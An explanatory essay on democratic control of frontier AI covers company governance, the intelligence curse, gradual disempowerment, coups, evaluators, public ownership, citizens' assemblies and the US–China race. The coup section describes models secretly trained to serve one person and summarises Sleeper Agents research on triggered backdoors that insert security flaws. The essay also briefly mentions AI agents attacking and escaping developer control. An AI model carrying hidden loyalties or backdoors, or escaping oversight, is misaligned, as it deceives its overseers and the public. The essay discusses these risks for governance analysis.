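After the restructuring that October, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the business and a special share that lets it control the board. Bracy points out that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole stake. The agreement with the attorneys general also lets a Foundation safety committee stop the release of a model.

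It is unclear whether the Foundation would use its power against the company. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, so they oversee a business they help to run. The second director who is not on the company's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding one.

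Formal control can also fail when people refuse to accept it. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they overruled popular founders.

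The public has no direct power over either company, though in OpenAI's case it can vote for the officials who enforce the agreement. Giving investors more votes would not necessarily make either company more democratic, because investors vote according to how much stock they own.

### When governments and companies need people less

OpenAI's employees could bring Altman back because the company needed them. Other workers have used the same power to set rules for AI. In 2023, Hollywood studios responded to writers' proposals on AI by offering annual meetings to discuss technology. After a 148-day strike, the writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI or treating it as a writer. The studios would have had less reason to settle if AI could already write good scripts.

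In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that most people could lose this kind of bargaining power. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil-rich governments often neglect their citizens because they can live on oil money without taxing them. AI could do for many governments what oil did for a few. The argument has six main steps:

| Step | Evidence or forecast? |
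|---|---|
| 1. Governments and employers share wealth and power partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service | Historical evidence, though scholars dispute how strong it is |
| 2. AI and robots become able to do most of this work more cheaply | Forecast; there is evidence for some tasks |
| 3. Companies and governments replace people, because those that don't will lose to those that do | Forecast, based on how competition usually works |
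| 4. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and governments come to depend on taxes from those owners | Forecast |
| 5. Governments and companies have less reason to educate, pay or listen to everyone else | Forecast, by analogy with oil states |
| 6. Elections and courts are too weak to prevent this | Forecast, and probably the most disputed step |

There is good evidence that governments need ordinary people today. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024. Military service has also helped people win rights. Americans lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote.

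The evidence from oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, the usual counterexample, already had a strong democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but most countries would have to adapt to AI much faster than Norway adapted to oil.

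METR found that AI is improving quickly at well-specified tasks, which supports part of the second step. Its findings don't show that AI can replace nurses, electricians or soldiers, or that people would accept AI in those jobs.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken public control without anyone planning it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people run them. Voters and customers influence them openly, while clerks, police officers and journalists also influence them by using their judgment and sometimes refusing orders. If a tax agency replaces its inspectors with AI, it saves money and perhaps makes fewer mistakes, but it no longer has inspectors who might refuse to target the president's opponents.

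The economic, political and cultural effects of AI could reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which may get them laws that favor further automation. If AI produces more of what people read and watch, it could also make them more comfortable with automation. Each decision might seem sensible to the people making it. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners of AI could eventually lose control, because anyone who slowed down to keep humans in charge would fall behind.

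The feedback between these systems is the most speculative part of the argument. Lobbying and automation already exist, but no country has yet automated enough of its economy and government to show whether the two would combine in this way.

### How a small group could seize power

Public control could also be lost quickly and deliberately, through a coup. Coups usually need many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190–0 to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

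Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass on that loyalty when it helped build later ones. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack opponents or design weapons.

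There is some experimental evidence that AI models could have secret loyalties. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. This shows that a developer could build a model with a hidden purpose, but following a simple trigger is much easier than helping someone take over a country without getting caught.

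Exclusive access already exists to some degree, since developers and officials can use models that the public can't. The remaining premises are forecasts, such as that governments will let AI control enough weapons and essential services to make human refusal irrelevant, or that one group will get far enough ahead to defeat everybody else. A coup would need much less automation than the intelligence curse, because its leaders could ignore most of the economy if they controlled the armed forces and a few key agencies.

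Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable models. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic already instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This rule is useful, but Anthropic can change it, and outsiders need access to training records and internal models to check whether a secret version of Claude follows it.

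### Why people might keep their power anyway

Voting rights can outlast the reasons people first won them. The US lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971 and ended the military draft in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Most retired people no longer work or serve in the army, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. If everyone had to live on state payments, they might defend those payments just as fiercely.

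Retired people have political influence even though they no longer work, which is a strong objection to the claim that political power simply follows economic usefulness. But they have allies among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the government still needs those workers. No democracy has yet had to survive with most of its citizens economically unnecessary. Voting also gives citizens little control between elections if officials no longer need people to carry out their orders.

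Another objection is that no one will have a monopoly on AI. Several companies compete, and open models are only months behind the best released ones. A citizens' group can download an open model, and neither a developer nor a president can easily take it back. That makes it harder for one person to gain exclusive abilities.

However, open models spread the software more widely than the hardware. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A charity with a capable model and a few computers can't run as many copies as a company with data centers. In the third step of Drago and Laine's argument, competition also works against people by pushing companies to replace workers.

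AI may also help people organize. With good AI tools, a civil society group with only one or two people following the EU code of practice could have compared every draft, found allies and written detailed amendments. Residents could use the same tools to understand a zoning application or prepare a petition without legal mistakes like those that stopped the vote in Marana. Governments and companies will also have AI, and they can use it to watch protesters or answer petitions without reading them. Cheap, widely available AI would probably help small groups most where they already have legal rights, such as the right to access records or force a referendum.

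These objections make a permanent loss of public power less likely, but they don't rule it out. They also depend on rights that would be harder to win later if the forecasts proved right. Taxpayers and workers still have bargaining power, which gives them a reason to seek binding rules now.

### Disclosure and outside evaluators

Public disclosure is the most direct remedy for secrecy, but existing laws still allow much of it. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's public records law exempts these summaries, so Californians can't use it to obtain them. Developers may also redact the safety documents they publish, though they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

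Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that scientists outside AI companies can form their own views. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but they stand to gain much less from moving fast. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly to a company.

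The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further. Cotra (2026) describes the group's plan in *Total research transparency would be nice*: an agreement with China that would let everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code, and run the same experiments. This would end the information gap, but it would also give away the information that Anthropic redacted, so it makes sense only if governments can stop developers and others from misusing what they learn.

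Without such an agreement, outside evaluators are the more practical option. METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR took no payment for the later assessment at Anthropic, although it accepted free use of AI models. Its president, Chris Painter, also testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 about incidents involving AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), so its work can reach elected officials.

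Outside evaluators can examine advanced models only if developers agree. METR works with several frontier developers, and any of them could refuse to let it return after a harsh report. A law could give approved evaluators a right of access and let a judge or independent official settle disputes over redactions. Public companies already have to let independent auditors examine their accounts, and it would be odd to check a developer's most dangerous models less strictly than its revenue.

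### Would public ownership help?

If AI makes its owners rich and most workers poorer, the public could become an owner and share the income, but a dividend alone would not give people control. Alaska has shared oil income this way since 1982, and its state fund paid most residents $1,702 in 2024. In 2016, though, the governor roughly halved the payment with a veto. Residents who depend on such money have little leverage unless they can vote out the politicians who cut it.

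A government can own shares in a company without getting much say in how it is run. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. A single "golden share" with specific veto rights would give a government more power over a frontier developer than an ordinary 10% stake.

Public ownership risks putting control in the hands of one politician. The US government got a golden share in US Steel in 2025, and the company's charter lets President Trump personally use the share's vetoes while he is in office. If a president held a similar share in a frontier AI developer, the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe might become easier. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the vetoes to an independent body, requiring it to publish each decision, and letting courts review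 those decisions.

Some developers have set aside shares for public purposes, but the public doesn't choose who runs these funds or what they pay for. Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on November 20. OpenAI's Foundation had about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. OpenAI's restructuring had only just finished, so the Foundation may give much more in future.

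A publicly built model would avoid dependence on private companies. Swiss public universities released one, Apertus, in 2025, along with details of its training data, but it was much smaller than the frontier models of the time. A government would have to spend billions of dollars a year to match those models, and it would then face the same questions about secrecy and control that the companies do.

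### An assembly that doesn't go home

A standing assembly could save the time it takes to find members, recruit speakers and explain the basics. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system since 2019. A council of 24 citizens serves for 18 months, chooses topics and calls separate assemblies to study them. The regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

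For frontier AI, members could spend their first months setting rules for common situations, then meet at short notice when a model failed a test or developers asked for an exception. If a third of the members changed every six months, some would always know the subject, and lobbyists would have less time to win over each group.

Members of an AI assembly would need to see secret evidence, and American federal grand juries suggest that they could. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 residents, usually serves for up to 18 months and meets in secret. It can demand documents and testimony, then decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. An AI assembly with similar powers could examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted without giving it to rival developers.

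Grand juries also show how such a body can fail, since they normally hear only the prosecutor's side and agree to bring charges in nearly all cases. An AI assembly that heard only from developers or the White House might approve almost everything they wanted. It would need its own staff, the right to call critics such as METR, and a way to publish its reasons without revealing secrets. If much of the evidence stayed secret, Lafont's objection to binding assemblies would be especially strong, because everyone else would still have to trust people they hadn't elected. The power to delay a release until elected legislators could vote would be easier to justify than the power to make the final decision.

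## Rivalry between companies and countries, and proposals for a global assembly

Voters who restrain AI development in their own country can give up a great deal for little added safety. If Americans voted to halt work on frontier AI until independent tests showed it was safe, they would lose investment, slow their medical research and perhaps weaken their military. But if Chinese developers carried on, Americans would still face much of the danger, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control can cause harm abroad.

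Americans seem willing to consider a pause. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Some of those supporters might change their minds if the pause applied only to American companies.

The argument that regulation would help rivals get ahead is much weaker against rules that would barely slow anyone down. OpenAI could tell the public sooner when it loses control of its agents, and doing so would not give China a lead. Governments with large markets can also regulate foreign developers that want to sell there, as the EU does by applying its AI Act to American companies. The argument is strongest against a pause or a long approval process, but American companies and officials often use it against binding regulation in general.

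### What AI companies pledged in September 2026

Companies have the same problem as countries, since one that slows down alone may lose its customers and best researchers to a rival. In July 2026, employees and executives of leading AI companies asked the US government for help in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,100 had signed it, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. The letter requested an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to a speech in SayIt (2026), a public archive. It asked governments to make a slowdown possible but did not ask them to start one immediately.

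On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though progress would still seem fast. Amodei said even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Two rivals responded within hours.

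| Executive | Position on pacing | Specific pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace of improvement | Permanent, employee-like access for outside evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | The same access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None known |

The firm pledges were about access, so a company could keep them without slowing down. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, in a study that began a month before the pledge and ended in late October. No published measurement since then shows that any frontier developer has slowed its overall progress.

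OpenAI did pause training its most capable models, but the July attack by its agents and Florida's lawsuit had given it other reasons to do so. By early October, Altman was also saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Austin quotes the remark, which Altman made while comparing OpenAI's approach to safeguards with Anthropic's.

The companies can't easily go further by agreeing among themselves, because the antitrust lawsuit filed in September treats an agreement to slow down as illegal. They may need a law that permits one. Amodei called for "democratic coordination" on safety limits, and in November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. President Trump discussed AI with company executives over lunch at the White House on September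 29. Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without political accountability.

### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that the race between companies and the race between the United States and China help to keep each other going. Companies say they can't slow down because China won't, so ending the international race would remove their best excuse.

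Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, so promises not to race are worthless unless somebody enforces them. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone, but it is a much smaller meal. All the hunters prefer the stag, and one would chase a hare only out of fear that somebody else will.

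In a stag hunt model of AI rivalry, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. A simple version of the game, with invented numbers, shows how much companies or countries must trust each other to achieve the safe pace.

Suppose a company gets S if everyone holds back, H if it races, and 0 if it holds back while anyone else races. If p is the chance that all its rivals hold back, then holding back is worth p × S on average and racing is worth H. The company should hold back if:

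p × S > H, which means p > H/S

With S = 10 and H = 4, the chance that all rivals will hold back has to be above 0.40 for the company to hold back too. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, which is just enough. With a fifth rival it trusts equally, the chance falls to 0.33 and the company should race. But if inspections raise its trust in the original four to 90% each, the chance rises to 0.66.

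Companies that mostly trust each other can still end up racing, and inspections could make a big difference. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because companies watch each other and their choices are probably linked. If the four rivals always made the same choice, the chance that all would hold back would be 80%. A small company far behind might race without spoiling the benefits of restraint for the others.

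### Do the payoffs fit the United States and China?

For two countries competing for military power, being the only one with far more capable AI could be worth much more than racing while the rival races too. This casts doubt on the simple game's assumption that racing is worth the same whatever the rival does.

Let T be the value of racing while the other country holds back, with S = 10 and H = 4 unchanged. Holding back is still worth 10p, but racing is now worth p × T + (1 − p) × 4. The table shows how high p, the probability that the other country holds back, must be before holding back is worth more than racing.

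| Value of racing alone (T) | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| 4, the same as when both race | Over 40% |
| 8 | Over 67% |
| 9 | Over 80% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough |

At 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on the claim that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead "that might ruin everyone, the leader included".

Neither the US nor the Chinese government would benefit from AI that nobody controls, and the Chinese Communist Party has particular reason to dislike a technology it can't control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But this agreement probably didn't require either country to give up much, so it doesn't show that either would give up a large advantage.

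Other evidence points toward a prisoner's dilemma. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to preserve its lead in AI. A joint slowdown would also affect the two countries differently, because Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

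A government that thinks the risks of AI are small might not want a slowdown even if its rival agreed to one, and in that case inspections wouldn't change its mind. The two governments' distrust of each other may therefore be a smaller obstacle to a slowdown than their disagreement with safety researchers about how dangerous AI is.

The stag hunt fits some kinds of AI better than others. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) reports that Tang told the Japanese broadcaster AI tools range "from bicycles to rockets". In Tang's view, translation is known to be safe and should keep improving quickly, while compute for systems nobody understands should go to safer uses. An agreement that covered only the most dangerous work, such as letting AI design more capable AI without close human supervision, would let both countries keep most of AI's benefits. It would be easier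 to accept than a general slowdown but harder to verify, because inspectors would have to tell dangerous research from other work in the same data center.

### A global assembly as a witness

Landemore and Tang say that players in a stag hunt need verification and a witness they all find credible. Outside evaluators could provide the verification, but companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use, so the evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier developers and national governments.

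Landemore, Sorota and Tang's *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) made the case for choosing participants by lottery. In remarks that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang also wanted local meetings for the billions of people who would not be drawn, and some direct democracy. Tang argued that randomly chosen groups tend to reach the same conclusions whether they have 1,000 members or 100,000, so a small group saves time. That argument is less convincing if the organizers ask a narrow question, as organizers did in Snohomish County.

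If a global assembly of 100 people reflected the world's population, it would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Most members would live in countries with no frontier AI developer, although AI could affect them just as much as people in countries that have one.

The assembly could play two different roles in a slowdown. It could act as a witness, hearing the evaluators' evidence and announcing whether developers were keeping to agreed limits. Or it could set the limits itself, including how much risk to accept and what evidence should allow companies to speed up again. Ordinary people are better suited to setting limits than to checking compliance.

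Governments would probably want their own inspectors to do the checking. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside an American one in Utah. Each side could trust the reports because its own people had written them. An assembly couldn't replace such inspectors, but it could question them and tell the public what they had found, which governments often prefer to keep secret.

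### Landemore's three-stage plan

A global assembly would take years to organize. In August 2026, Landemore proposed starting with something faster, with the aim of writing a constitution for AI that most people in the world could accept.

| Stage | What happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation by chatbot | AI companies' models ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models combine the answers into a draft. | Months |
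| 2. Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with each other in real time, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it. | Longer, but still fairly quick |
| 3. Assemblies | Local and national assemblies meet in every country, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the draft. | Several years |

If AI advances too fast for the third stage, the first stage will at least have produced a draft. Companies could report the first stage's results by region so that an average doesn't hide disagreements. For example, Landemore expects more concern about individual privacy in the West, and more about economic development and national control of data in Africa and India.

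Only AI companies can reach so many people so quickly. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, Meta has reported a billion for its AI, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. Many people presumably use more than one, so the totals can't be added together. OpenAI and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their users would include few people from the most important rival country. Landemore invites Chinese technology leaders to help, but Chinese companies' chatbots have to follow government censorship rules.

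Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy because its participants might not represent humanity. Models can also bias a summary in ways that are hard to trace. A debate among several models would leave a record of the positions adopted and dropped, but a few companies would still control all of the models. The reasons the models generated might also miss some human views, so Landemore wants people to check the draft in the later stages.

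Landemore defends starting with an unrepresentative group by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without any women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. This comparison is weak, since the correction was slow and Landemore proposes the chatbot stage because there may not be much time. American women had to organize for decades and didn't win the vote nationwide until 1920, more than 130 years after the states ratified the Constitution.

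The final constitution would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research, chip supplies on favorable terms, and diplomatic credibility. The threat of losing chip supplies could sway European governments, which depend on foreign suppliers, but could hardly sway the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

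Landemore accepts that many countries violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights daily. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, but the main binding treaty on civil and political rights came into force only in 1976, which suggests that a global constitution would also take effect slowly. It might gradually change what governments consider acceptable, but it probably couldn't slow an AI race whose outcome could be clear within a few years.

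### What exists so far

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate and ecology showed that organizers can recruit ordinary people from around the world. A lottery weighted by population picked 100 points on a map. Local partners looked for volunteers near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world population on traits such as age, gender and education. Members from about 50 countries, including China, met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, many with help from interpreters.

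The assembly's members presented a declaration at the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. The negotiators did not have to respond to it, and no known part of their agreement came from it. The assembly is therefore good evidence that such a body can meet, but not that governments will listen to it.

In early 2024, Landemore wrote of plans to launch a permanent global assembly at the UN Summit of the Future that September, and called it perhaps the best chance yet for public involvement in global AI governance. The summit did not create the assembly. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was being set up but would begin with climate.

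Governments at the summit agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can exchange views there, but the dialogue can't make rules, and randomly chosen residents have no formal role.

A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI proposes connecting local community assemblies to international meetings, so that governments hear from people affected by AI and local groups help push for reform. According to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign warns in its white paper that AI governance without such participation will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. About 30 organizations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Ugandan Women in AI. Its website lists no frontier developer among its supporters.

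The campaign launched the white paper around the Geneva meeting and published recommendations for the next Dialogue on July 31. In September, it held workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The preparations are sensible, but no government has publicly promised to respond to the assemblies.

Connected by Data, which currently runs the campaign's secretariat, set out five designs for global deliberation in 2024. The Living Library lists them as an independent global assembly, a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, dialogues in many countries, a large online consultation, and adding AI to the agenda of other assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) gives an example of the last design, in which experts might pay a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental effects. That would be the cheapest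 way to start, but a climate assembly couldn't do much about the AI race. A review of AI summits might do more, because citizens could respond to particular promises by governments and companies.

### Could it work without free speech, enforcement or the United States?

Members from authoritarian countries might not be able to speak freely. A Chinese member who accused a Chinese developer of cheating could face punishment at home, and officials might interfere with recruitment. Organizers could hide members' identities, but a government could probably identify 17 people if it wanted to. Leaving China out would avoid the problem, but the assembly could then not serve as a witness between the two countries. As a compromise, the assembly could set standards while inspectors from both governments reported violations, so that no member had to accuse anyone.

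An assembly also can't punish a country that breaks its promises. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) agrees that voluntary pledges are not enough, because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang points to the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a model, which set dates for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join, which gave them a reason to join. Governments could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that reject inspections. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes for the chemicals, while a company or army that wants the most capable AI has no obvious substitute for it. Those who held back on AI would give up more, so the penalties for cheating would have to be larger.

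The US government's opposition may be the biggest obstacle. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. In November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. An assembly of 100 people, four of them American, is unlikely to persuade this administration.

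American presidents have accepted international limits when they thought other countries would too. Ronald Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, supported both the Montreal Protocol and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the Soviet Union. Governments negotiated both agreements directly, so an assembly isn't necessary for an agreement. It could, however, help decide what the agreement should protect.

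American voters could also support restraint without the US going first. Congress could pass limits on frontier AI that would take effect only after China adopted similar ones and inspectors confirmed it. Some US states have taken this approach to presidential elections, agreeing to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined. A conditional law would do Americans little harm if China refused, and Beijing would know exactly what it had to do for American developers to slow down.
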